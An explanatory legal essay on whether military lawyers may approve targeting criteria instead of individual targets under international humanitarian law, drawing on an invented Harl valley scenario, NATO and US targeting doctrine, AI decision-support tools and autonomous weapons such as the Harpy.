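# Legal approval of targeting criteria instead of individual targets

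## What is approved when a lawyer approves a targeting criterion

Before an attack, a military legal adviser can review one proposed target, with the intelligence on it, and say whether the law permits attacking it. Or the adviser can approve a rule for picking targets, based on a class of objects, a pattern of behaviour, or a score above a cut-off in a computer program, which soldiers or a machine then apply whenever it fits. Approving a rule once for use in many cases is criteria-level approval. Some forms of it are old and routine, but others are bitterly disputed, mostly over individual assessment, which is a judgment, based on current information, about the particular person or object that a force is about to attack.

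In an invented case, an army is fighting in the Harl valley, where the enemy fires rockets from lorries and then drives off. The staff propose a rule that every lorry carrying a rocket launcher in the valley is a target. The legal adviser reads the intelligence, finds nothing wrong with the rule and clears it, and the commander adopts it. Over the next month, drone crews attack forty lorries under the rule, and the adviser never sees any of them.

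Three questions are easy to run together here:

1. Is the class lawful to attack? (the class question)
2. Do the features that the crews go by pick out that class? (the features question)
3. Is this lorry a member of it? (the individual question)

The adviser has answered the class question, which was not hard. The features question is more about evidence than law. From several thousand metres up, a crew sees a flatbed carrying long tubes, perhaps under a tarpaulin, and a load of irrigation pipe looks much the same. Say the crews recognise nine launchers in ten and mistake one pipe lorry in ten for a launcher. In February, with ten launchers and ten pipe lorries on the road, they pick out nine launchers and one farmer's lorry. In April, the farmers are relaying their channels and there are ninety pipe lorries, so under the same rule the crews pick out nine launchers and nine farmers' lorries.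 The adviser may or may not have asked about irrigation pipe before clearing the rule.

An adviser approving a criterion cannot decide whether a particular lorry is a lawful target, because nobody yet knows which lorries will turn up. Unless someone decides that later, nobody does. Correctly recognising a launcher is not always enough to decide it. The launcher may be a wreck on its way to a scrap dealer, or its crew may be surrendering, which protects them but not the launcher.

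Legal scholars divide the problem in similar ways. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) splits the use of target-finding software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and asks what checks each stage needs.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight, whichever of them started the war. Most of its rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

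Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time". Schmitt (2024) explains these terms in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, the write-up of a US Naval War College workshop where experienced military lawyers and academics worked through invented targeting problems. Weapons and military equipment qualify by nature. A civilian building qualifies by use if the enemy now stores arms in it, and by purpose if the attacker reasonably expects the enemy to do so. The contribution need not be large, but it must be "actual and discernible", and a speculative advantage does not count as definite.

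A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature, so the class question in Harl was easy. A rule for attacking "every lorry that supplies the enemy" would rest on use, which can change from one trip to the next. Even a launcher has to meet the second part of the test on the day of the attack.

People are more difficult. In a war between states, a force may attack combatants, chiefly members of the enemy's regular armed forces, because of their status. *On Target* (Schmitt and Widmar, 2014) states that the extent of their involvement in the fighting is irrelevant, though a force may not attack the wounded, the captured, those who have clearly surrendered, medics or chaplains. Members of organised armed groups, meaning non-state forces with enough structure to fight as a unit, also lose civilian protection from attack, but who counts as a member is contested. The United States and Israel hold that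 a force may target every member; the ICRC, by Schmitt's account, treats members as civilians unless they have a "continuous combat function".

Everyone else is a civilian, and Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under the ICRC's test, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm, or to inflict death, injury or destruction on protected people or objects, if it would cause that harm directly, and if it is designed to help one party to the detriment of the other. The ICRC also reads "for such time" narrowly. If a Harl villager drives a launcher to its firing point every Friday, the ICRC would consider the villager open to attack while preparing, driving out, taking part and coming back, but protected for the rest of the week. The United States rejects this "revolving door" and would restore protection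 only if the villager stopped for good. The disagreement matters for targeting criteria because, on the ICRC's reading, a rule about conduct may describe someone correctly on Friday and wrongly on Saturday, while a rule about uniforms can stay accurate for the length of a war.

AP I also requires attackers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian (Article 50(1)). Article 52(3) similarly requires them, in case of doubt, to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not being used for military action. Neither article expresses the required certainty as a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that treating it as a particular threshold does not match how forces target in practice. Some parties to AP I, including Britain, add that the presumption does not override a commander's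 duty to protect their troops.

Two more rules apply even when the target is plainly military. Proportionality bans an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For the Harl lorry, that depends on whether it is standing in an empty field or outside a clinic, which cannot be known from the text of the rule. The second rule requires precautions. The duty to verify, in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of AP I, falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military, and not civilians, civilian property or anything under special protection. Other parts of the article require care in choosing weapons and tactics, and oblige the attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or that the civilian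 harm would be excessive. Schmitt, following the US Law of War Manual, defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

### What binds the United States and Israel

Neither the United States nor Israel is among the 174 parties to AP I. Both are still bound by customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. According to Schmitt and Widmar, the two countries regard nearly all of the treaty's targeting provisions as custom. These include distinction, the two-part test for objects, the protection of civilians who are not directly participating, proportionality, and the core of the rules on precautions, including feasible steps to verify the target. Custom also matters because AP I covers international armed conflicts, while much of the argument about criteria concerns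 wars against armed groups, where the customary rules on targeting are very similar.

The United States differs from the treaty on peripheral points. It does not accept the word "all" in "all feasible precautions", and it does not describe its own obligations in terms of the "constant care" for civilians that Article 57(1) requires.

The US Department of Defense has changed its position on doubt about whether a target is civilian. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the original 2015 text of the Law of War Manual said that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". A second Lieber Institute post on the revision quotes the Manual's concern that enemy fighters would exploit such a presumption by mixing with civilians. Since 2023 the Manual has told commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information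 available at the time indicates a military objective. This is close to the treaty rule in AP I, but the AP I presumption holds for as long as there is doubt, while the American one, as worded, ends once the information indicates a military objective. A lorry's match with the approved features is itself information of that kind, so the protection the presumption gives depends largely on how strong a match has to be.

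### What the legal adviser does

Article 82 of AP I obliges states to have legal advisers available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". The ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces* also treats the duty as customary law and says states have latitude in how they meet it, with some placing advisers at nearly every level of command, some only at higher headquarters, and some calling on them as needed. Article 82 does not require a lawyer to look at every target. If the law demands an individual assessment of the lorry in Harl, a drone crew or a battery commander may make it.

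According to the factsheet, commanders, not legal advisers, make the decision and are responsible for it. "Legal approval" is therefore shorthand for a commander's decision made with a lawyer's advice. The Pentagon likewise told CNN in 2026 that the operator and the chain of command, not the AI tool itself, are responsible for using the tool lawfully.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* quotes an American army lawyer on the Second World War: "We were far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger." Advisers now describe their part in targeting as "intimate", but they still work mostly from facts that others supply. Végh's *A Five-Step Legal Assessment in the Joint Targeting Process* places the detailed legal review at the point where staff validate a proposed target, and describes the adviser's job as applying the law to the facts, calculations and operational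 assumptions that others present. Practice may vary, since an account of Israeli procedure in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, describes later-stage reviewers, including legal advisers, who also check the factual claims.

A lawyer who reviews targets one by one may, like a lawyer who approves a rule, be relying on a file that somebody else compiled. But the file for a single target is about one lorry, whereas the file for a rule is about lorries in general, so the lawyer reviewing a single target has some chance of noticing if the file is wrong about that lorry.

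### Why armies want rules

The most obvious reason to approve criteria instead of individual targets is the number of targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. One lawyer working full time would need more than nine years to review a list that long at half an hour per target.

Faster targeting also means that legal work has to be done earlier. In a 2020 exercise that Breaking Defense (2021) describes, the US Army used AI to find possible targets in satellite images and pass them to artillery in "tens of seconds", compared with "tens of minutes" for the traditional process. A person still approved each order before it reached the guns. But legal review is usually part of a formal staff process, which cannot run at that pace, so any legal thinking about such a strike has to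 happen largely beforehand. Some US military lawyers are already preparing for this kind of fast war. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) traces their effort to define how the law applies to large-scale combat against an opponent such as China.

Military lawyers are also scarce, and armies need them for other work. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, reports that roughly 600 US military lawyers had served as immigration judges or special assistant US attorneys. Losing them would matter even if only a few were targeting specialists.

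Consistency is perhaps the most respectable motive for approving a criterion instead of individual targets. Two advisers on different shifts, or from different countries in a coalition, may disagree about the same tubes on the same flatbed, and a written rule gives the crews one answer. If the rule is bad, the crews will repeat the same mistake until somebody notices. Opinio Juris argues that when software does the matching, short decision cycles also leave less room for deliberation, and authoritative-looking output encourages people to defer to it.

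None of these motives makes the practice lawful or unlawful. Once an adviser has cleared the rule for the Harl valley and a commander has adopted it, the question is how far applying that rule to a lorry meets the legal requirement to assess that lorry, and what, if anything, someone must still do before the crew fires.

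## How military doctrine approves sets of targets in advance

Military doctrine, the official guidance for commanders and their staffs, sets out how armed forces choose targets. It shows who approves what, and when, but it cannot make an attack lawful. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a cycle of six phases, which starts from broad classes of target that governments have approved and ends with an assessment of the damage. Between those two points, somebody is supposed to examine the specific target before the force attacks it. How thoroughly they can do this depends largely on how much warning they have had.

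Suppose the army in the Harl valley is a NATO force and the enemy stores its rockets in a disused dairy. The dairy will still be there next week, so the staff can take it through the whole targeting cycle. A lorry that leaves the dairy at noon may be hidden under trees by ten past, before the staff can complete the cycle.

### From a target set to a target list

In NATO, the first approval is political and comes from the North Atlantic Council, where member governments sit. The Council decides which target sets the force may work on. A target set is a class of targets with a shared function, such as air defences or missiles. The headquarters of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), one of NATO's top military commanders, drafts the sets with the commander of the operation. The drafts then go through NATO's Military Committee to the Council, which can attach conditions. A commander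 who wants to attack something outside the approved sets has to send a request up the same chain.

NATO gives 24 examples of target sets for a war against a state. Some are obviously military, but the list also includes electric power, religious leadership and "general public". A force can engage the general public without attacking it, because NATO counts broadcasts and other attempts at persuasion as ways of engaging a target. Still, the sets "do not differentiate between military and civilian facilities", so the Council's approval does not settle even the class question, whether the law permits attacks on things of that kind. If the Council approves "electric power", the staff may start work on power stations, but a legal adviser who reads the list at this point sees only the name of the set. The doctrine warns that calling something a target does not mean that a force may lawfully attack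 it.

The next step is target development, in which analysts turn to individual targets. For the dairy, they record what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and how much that matters. Once the file is good enough, the dairy goes on a list of candidate targets. Intelligence specialists then check the file's accuracy, and staff at least one level above the operational headquarters coordinate this check.

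A validation board decides whether the dairy becomes a target. The commander of the operation or a delegate chairs it, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether attacking the dairy would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) allow it, and whether the sources are credible. At this stage the legal adviser sees a file about this particular building and can ask for more intelligence.

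Validation is therefore approval of an individual target, although NATO uses the word "target" loosely enough that a single entry can be an organisation.

The dairy can now go on one of two lists:

- The joint target list holds validated targets that the commander has not yet ordered anyone to attack.
- The restricted target list holds valid targets with limits on when or how the force may attack them. The dairy might go here if the commander wanted it left alone until a nearby market had closed. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it.

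A separate no-strike list names places that law or policy protects, such as hospitals. Allies disagree about when a place should come off the list, so they could reach different answers from the same evidence. Under NATO's text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post stays protected as long as it also treats patients. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that "objects are either military objectives or they are not" and that NATO's wording would let an enemy shield a headquarters by putting it in a working hospital.

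After a target is validated, planners choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm. The commander then approves a joint prioritised target list, which is a formal order to the air, land and naval commands to attack the targets on it. Legal issues are considered again at this point, and NATO wants formal records of the advice given, especially at validation and at the commander's decision.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the targeting cycle as a series of political, operational, legal and other filters that progressively narrow a pool of candidates. These filters are probably less independent than they appear, because the validation board and the commander both rely largely on the file that the analysts compiled. If an informant mistakes crates of milk bottles for crates of rockets and the intelligence check misses the error, later reviewers have little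 information that would reveal it.

### Positive identification

Before attacking, the force must confirm that it has found the intended target. NATO defines positive identification as recognition that gives "reasonable certainty" that an entity with a known function and location is a valid military objective. A crew may rely on sight, electronic signals or equipment that distinguishes friend from foe, and may use biometric data to identify a person. Validation at a higher level of command does not relieve lower commanders of their own legal responsibilities.

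For the dairy, this check mostly means matching a building to a file. The crew can see whether it is the right building, but usually not whether it still contains rockets. A crew can therefore identify a building correctly and attack it based on a file that went out of date months ago.

After a strike goes wrong, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the file or the identification was at fault. US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. The US Department of Defense had made no official statement about the strike as of mid-July, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

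### Targets that turn up late

The dairy is a case of deliberate targeting, which deals with validated targets that the force already knows about. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. Some of these are already on a list, and some have unfinished files. Others are surprises, which the force may attack if they "meet criteria specific to operational objectives". A surprise target has no file, so the criteria have to provide much of the justification that the file provided for attacking the dairy.

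NATO still expects the staff to develop, validate and prioritise an unexpected target, but more quickly. A drone finds the lorry, other sensors fix its position, and the staff track it. They then check the target against the rules of engagement and the limits on civilian harm, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, and get approval to attack. All of this may have to happen in the ten minutes before the lorry reaches the trees.

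For the most urgent targets, commanders prepare a matrix in advance. These rows come, slightly simplified, from NATO's own example:

| Type of target | Who may approve the attack | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| High-threat surface-to-air missile | Commander of the air, land or naval component | Attack with any available asset if it threatens, or soon will threaten, planned air missions |
| Loaded Nodong missile launcher | Commander of the operation | Attack immediately with any available asset if NATO forces or key infrastructure are within range |
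| Hostile political leadership | SACEUR | Limit the leader's ability to exercise control, or capture the leader |

The Nodong row closely resembles the Harl rule. It is a criteria-level approval, written before any launcher had appeared and applicable to every launcher that fits. The staff on duty still have to establish that the vehicle is a Nodong launcher, is loaded and is close enough to matter. The full matrix also covers the authorised level of civilian harm and who contributes to positive identification.

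The doctrine lists "timely access" to a legal adviser among the conditions for attacking such targets successfully, but an adviser can be available without reviewing each target. It also requires a legal assessment before any engagement but does not specify that a lawyer must make it.

Army units often work with a shorter cycle, in which they decide what to look for, detect it, attack it and assess the result. In the first step they write target selection standards, which are criteria for how good a detection must be before anyone acts on it. These cover the accuracy of the location, the age of the report and whether the target is moving, among other things. In Harl, a standard might require a sighting less than ten minutes old that places the lorry to within fifty metres. This helps with part of the features question, but a report can meet the standard even if the lorry is carrying only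 irrigation pipe.

Positive identification therefore means something different for the dairy and for the lorry. At the dairy, the crew confirms an assessment that other people have already made of that building. Nobody has already assessed an unexpected lorry, so the crew and the staff supporting it are the first people, and possibly the only ones, to consider whether the lorry is a lawful target.

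NATO excludes close combat from these procedures and has a separate category, "combat engagement", for attacks too immediate for either deliberate or dynamic targeting. The law and the rules of engagement still apply, but in practice each target gets whatever assessment the soldier on the spot can manage.

### Who may approve the attack

Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack, and who holds it depends on the kind of target. NATO wants commanders to delegate it to the lowest practical level. Before doing so, a commander must consider the target set, the risk, the weapon and the likely civilian harm. In close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, commanders can delegate it to the controller who directs the aircraft. Commanders must refer attacks beyond their authority to the next level up, and decisions on the most sensitive targets can go as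 high as the North Atlantic Council. Each government can also refuse to let its forces take part.

There is a good case for delegation. A controller on a ridge above the valley may see the lorry far better than a general two hundred miles away, and the lorry may have fired by the time the general answers. But different people developed the file on the dairy, checked it, validated the target, approved the attack and identified the building. When authority is delegated to a low level and time is short, a handful of people in one room may do all of that for the lorry. They may know more about the lorry than the validation board knew about the dairy, but they have nobody to give them a second opinion.

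### Declaring a force hostile

Rules of engagement can also approve a class of people as targets. In US practice, a senior authority may declare a force hostile. Troops may then attack its members once they have identified them, without waiting for the hostile act or sign of hostile intent that self-defence requires. NATO's examples of target sets similarly include forces, groups and individuals defined by the rules of engagement.

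Such a declaration adds little against a regular army, since combatants' status already makes them lawful targets and troops can recognise them by their uniforms and vehicles. If an armed group has no uniforms, the hardest part is working out how soldiers can recognise its members, and naming the group doesn't settle that. Somebody still has to decide whether carrying a rifle, or sleeping in a certain house, is enough.

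A declaration also cannot expand who may lawfully be attacked. If the commander in Harl declared "everyone who helps the rocket crews" hostile, a villager who sold the crews bread would still be a civilian.

At least one NATO member wanted this kind of category strictly limited. In a reservation to an earlier edition of the NATO doctrine, it insisted that troops in Afghanistan could use force against "terrorists" as adversaries only under the definition and conditions in specific rules of engagement.

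### American doctrine

The US counterpart is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Végh, working from the 2013 edition, describes six phases that closely match NATO's. In Végh's example, a commander wants to stop the enemy from supplying its forces. The staff select supply units and equipment as targets, have them legally validated, choose air strikes and assign the strikes to a squadron. The squadron does its own analysis before attacking.

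Végh points out a legal risk in planning backwards from a desired effect: a staff may come to treat anything that contributes to the effect as a military advantage, when the law defines military advantage more narrowly. In Harl, planners trying to stop the rockets could move from targeting launchers to targeting fuel lorries, and then the garage that repairs the lorries. Each step sounds reasonable, so somebody has to ask at each one whether the object still meets the legal test.

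The American reservations to the NATO text show how the two systems differ. The United States defines a target more narrowly, as something that performs a function for the threat, which leaves less room for a set called "general public". It requires intelligence, operations and legal staff to review targets. NATO also presumes, when there is doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected that presumption in 2021, two years before the Pentagon changed its manual on that point.

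According to the 2018 edition of the American doctrine, as quoted by Sari, dynamic targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail before execution". The US Air Force's 2026 doctrine keeps the category and describes it as targets that the force identified too late, or did not select in time, for deliberate targeting.

### Software in the cycle

Militaries now use AI tools at every stage of this process, though Sari finds that no existing system automates all of it. The tools are best suited to finding targets. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in drone video and satellite images. Other programs compare a possible target with the known features of a class, and some reportedly help to rank targets. Checking the quality of intelligence is harder to automate because it often means judging whether a source is credible.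 Programs can support validation by comparing separate sources, as Israel's Habsora system reportedly does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes such decision-support tools, which can assist in several phases, from autonomous weapons, which act in the phase when the force attacks.

Targeting software is already in wide use. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, has roughly 80,000 users. CSIS extrapolated that figure from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and a claim by Palantir, the software's maker, that the number doubles every six months. At one step in the software, people can check the labels that other Maven programs have put on objects.

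*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used the software to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

Both halves of Cooper's statement can be true, but together they can leave less time to check each target. For example, a validation board that sits for eight hours would have twelve minutes for each of forty candidates. If software helped analysts produce four hundred, the board would have 72 seconds for each. Its legal duties would be the same, and a person would still approve or reject each target. A commander could add boards or accept a backlog, but would then lose some of the speed that justified the software. Perry World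 House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns, citing reports from Gaza, that using these tools to speed up the cycle can encourage people to rely on unverified output.

Machine nomination also changes what the board reviews. An analyst usually nominates the dairy because of something the analyst has learned about it. A program that nominates the dairy because it resembles other rocket depots is applying a general criterion. A second sensor that confirms the resemblance makes it more certain that the building has those features, but does not show that there are rockets inside. If the board then treats the match as sufficient, the target has passed through the deliberate cycle without an individual assessment. According to Sari, some tools inform a decision that stays open, while others may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

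With a decision-support tool, at least one person is still involved between the program's output and the attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target with no further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored set of features called a target profile. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has worked in roughly this way since 1980, mainly against incoming missiles and in places with few civilians. An autonomous weapon searching for launchers in the Harl valley would also detect farmers' lorries, and after launch no person would carry out positive identification of any vehicle.

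## Whether each target must be verified before it is attacked

The duty to verify targets in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of AP I may apply to a type of target or to each individual target. Which reading is correct determines whether a commander may send out a weapon that hits vehicles no person has looked at. If the duty applies to launchers as a type, the commander may have fulfilled it weeks earlier by adopting the rule for attacking them. If it applies to each vehicle, a person or a machine still has to check that vehicle.

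### The argument for checking the particular target

Sari argues that the duty concerns the vehicle. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The attacker must verify "the objectives to be attacked".
2. A weapon strikes a particular person or object, never a class.
3. Knowing that a class is lawful to attack does not reveal whether a particular thing belongs to it.
4. So clearing the class does not, by itself, verify the objective.

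Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute, but step 1 is weaker. The argument works only if "objectives" means particular things rather than types of things, and a staff officer could naturally say that the objectives to be attacked this month are rocket launchers and radars.

The drafting history suggests that each target must be verified before it is attacked. In 1958 the ICRC published draft rules under which planners had to make sure that "the objective, or objectives, to be attacked" were military and were "duly identified". Its commentary added that the target should belong to a category of generally recognised military importance. The drafters therefore wanted planners to identify the target as well as check its category, which suggests that the category check alone was not enough. The commentary on the 1973 draft of AP I required identification "in a given case" and ruled out an attack when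 the attacker had no information about the existence or whereabouts of a military objective.

In the negotiations that followed, states argued about how hard an attacker must try to identify targets correctly. Britain objected that a duty to "ensure" correct identification was unrealistically absolute. Belgium wanted an obligation of means, not results. The final text of 1977 dropped "identified" and required everything feasible to "verify" targets, but in the objections that Sari reports, states disputed only how strong the duty should be or who bore it, and none proposed that checking a class of targets would be enough.

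The presumptions in case of doubt also fit individual targets better than classes of targets, since they concern the status of *a person* or *an object*. In Harl, the attacker's doubt is about the flatbed on the road, not about rocket launchers as a class. AP I bans attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective", and its definition of a military objective refers to the circumstances at the time. Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch scholar of the law of war, concluded from that definition that commanders cannot rely "exclusively" on abstract categories, which still allows them to rely on categories in part.

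National manuals mostly agree, some more firmly than others. Denmark's extends verification to anything that can clarify the specific nature of the person or object, and treats a place on an approved target list as enough only if the intelligence stays current until the attack. Norway's requires a force planning to attack a person to find "the right person", and to identify them again if it loses sight of them. Britain's requires constant review of target lists, because a building that housed an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the headquarters moves out. The American manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target. That wording supports Sari the least, because if a commander intends to attack any launcher that appears, anything that turns out to be a launcher is arguably the intended target.

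The best-known judgment on this question is *Targeted Killings*, in which Israel's Supreme Court ruled in December 2006 on the state's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The court neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole. It held that before attacking a civilian for taking a direct part in hostilities, the army needs "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about that person's identity and activity, and it described this burden as heavy. As Sari points out, a force can meet that requirement only for a particular individual. But the policy concerned people the army had already selected, so the court did not have to decide how far a force may rely on a pattern or a profile.

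International judges have also looked at particular targets. The tribunal that tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town searched for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. The mere possibility that enemy forces were inside the walls was no defence. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, the judges refused to infer from the character of the zones that attacks there were lawful.

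This is strong evidence that the attacker has to verify the individual lorry and not just the class. It doesn't establish how, since comparing the lorry in view with an approved set of features is one way of checking it.

### The four parts of verification

Sari breaks the duty into four components, which makes it easier to see how much of the work a criterion can do beforehand.

The attacker gathers evidence about the possible target and the situation around it. A criterion can specify what to collect, and the staff can find out in advance how many pipe lorries use the valley, but the criterion cannot show what is on the road on the afternoon of the attack.

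**Reliability assessment.** The attacker judges how far to trust that evidence. The American manual lists this assessment first among its feasible precautions, and an expert manual on air and missile warfare adds that attackers should allow for enemy disinformation. An adviser can approve a standard in advance, such as a maximum age for a sighting, but someone still has to judge whether a particular sighting meets it, for example one made through haze and at an awkward angle.

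**Legal characterisation** is the attacker's decision about whether the thing is a military objective. A criterion is mainly useful at this step, because the adviser can decide once that rocket launchers are military objectives instead of repeating the analysis for each of forty launchers.

**Individuation** means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the earlier steps concerned. For an unexpected lorry, the attacker decides that it is one of the launchers the rule covers, which no criterion can do before the lorry appears.

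Sari treats legal characterisation as complete once a human has defined a class of military objectives. This is nearly right for launchers, except for the occasional wrecked one. But it is badly wrong for classes whose members are military objectives only because of how they are used, since much of their legal characterisation also has to wait until the particular vehicle is assessed.

### How hard to look, and how sure to be

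A crew that does everything feasible and still hits a farmer by mistake has not breached the duty to verify in AP I. Commanders deciding what is feasible may consider the danger to troops who would have to go closer and the other demands on scarce surveillance aircraft. New Zealand's manual also directs them to consider how complete their existing information is.

This gives a commander some room to rely on a criterion. If the crew gets one glimpse of a lorry before it reaches the trees, comparing that glimpse with the approved features may be all the crew can do. If a second drone is available overhead, the crew can do more, even if the adviser approved a rule under which one sighting is enough, because approving a criterion does not reduce what is feasible on the day.

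States also disagree about how sure the attacker must be. Sari collects their standards:

- Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where there is "substantial doubt".
- Norway permits an attack only if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful.
- France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty".
- The United States asks for an honest belief in good faith, which excludes "mere speculation". Being a man of military age is not enough on its own.

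The ICRC's 1987 commentary on AP I is stricter than any of these, since it requires planners to seek more information if they have even slight doubt. Many lawyers reject that requirement as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

The Harl crews still recognise nine launchers in ten and mistake one pipe lorry in ten for a launcher, but the same rule can meet a standard in one month and fail it in another.

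| Traffic on the road | Launchers picked out | Pipe lorries picked out | Chance that a match is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launchers, 10 pipe lorries (February) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 launchers, 40 pipe lorries (March) | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| 10 launchers, 90 pipe lorries (April) | 9 | 9 | 50% |

In April a match fails Norway's test, and an even chance of hitting a farmer must surely count as substantial doubt in Britain. In March a match meets the Norwegian minimum, but few people would call 69 per cent reasonable certainty. The adviser approved the same wording for every month, but the traffic changed with the irrigation season, so a force that relies on the rule has to monitor the traffic as well as the lorry.

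A second look can make the rule reliable. Suppose another crew examines every match in April, with the same error rates but independent mistakes. Both crews will identify about eight of the ten launchers as launchers, along with about one of the ninety pipe lorries, so when they agree on a match, they will be right about nine times in ten. If the two crews see the same tarpaulin from the same height, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second look will add much less. This is a good reason to prefer several independent types of intelligence, as the Danish manual does.

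Writing a required percentage of certainty into the rule would not solve the problem either. Sari agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause. A crew might lawfully act on weaker evidence against a launcher that is about to fire on a town than against one parked for the night.

The attacker may verify a target by technical means instead of human sight. The 1973 commentary mentions reconnaissance by human or technical means. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly, so the duty to verify can include using those means.

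On this evidence, an attacker may rely on a pre-approved criterion when applying it amounts to a current check on the individual target. In Harl, the crew could rely on the criterion only if its features distinguished launchers from pipe lorries on the roads that week, the crew were working from recent information, and no better check was practicable in the time available. A match from the day before would not be enough unless someone had tracked the lorry since or found it again.

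### Two weapons that choose among targets

The crews in Harl at least look at the lorry, but the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, attacks without a crew looking at the target. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, its operators programme it to fly to a chosen area, where it searches for radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. If an emission matches, the Harpy dives on the source. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The operators need not know beforehand where any radar is, and the weapon can reportedly search for two and a half hours.

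The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. According to Rafael, it learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike, then compares them with its camera images. In standard use, a person allocates a particular target to each bomb. But Rafael said in 2019 that the user's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether a bomb that failed to find its target could switch to another, and that automatic selection of a second target was a possible upgrade. Sari therefore imagines a more autonomous weapon of this type that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, ranks those it finds and attacks them.

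The components divide between people and machine as follows:

| Component | Harpy | SPICE-250-type weapon, as Sari imagines it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the signature library; the weapon detects emissions | People approve the target profiles; the weapon scans the ground |
| Reliability assessment | People set how close a match must be; the weapon makes the comparison | People set a level of confidence; the weapon compares each object with the profiles |
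| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon can alter its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, when it confirms an emitter and dives | The weapon, when it classifies an object, chooses it and tracks it |

On paper the two columns are very similar, but they differ in how much a match proves. An emission from an air-defence radar is close to being what makes the radar a military objective. It also shows that the radar is working at that moment, which removes most of the worry about wrecks and scrap dealers. A match does not establish who owns the radar. If a neutral neighbour had the same model just across the border, the operators would have to draw the search area carefully to exclude it.

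A camera relies on proxies for the legal category of a target. The outline of a gun barrel on a tracked vehicle is good evidence of a self-propelled gun, but a gun that its crew abandoned last week has the same outline. How reliably the proxy indicates the legal category depends on the weapon's training and on what else is in the area. The SPICE-type weapon must also keep tracking its chosen target between detection and impact, since switching to another vehicle would undo the individuation. Sari is also concerned that a weapon that learned to adjust its own profiles or level of certainty would come close to rewriting the legal characterisation that people had approved.

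The Harpy's criterion therefore does much of what an individual assessment would do, at least in establishing whether an object is military. We can say the same of a criterion based on appearance only if we know a good deal about the particular place. On this description, neither weapon accounts for the harm to civilians near the target, which an attacker can assess properly only after the target is known.

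### When the check has to happen

The disagreement among lawyers is about what these weapons' users must do before they let go.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, argues that the users of an autonomous weapon must determine whether its attacks will be lawful when they activate it, because human beings must make that determination and cannot hand it over to a machine. The determination has to cover every strike that could follow, throughout the area where the weapon operates and for as long as it is active. Users must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time.

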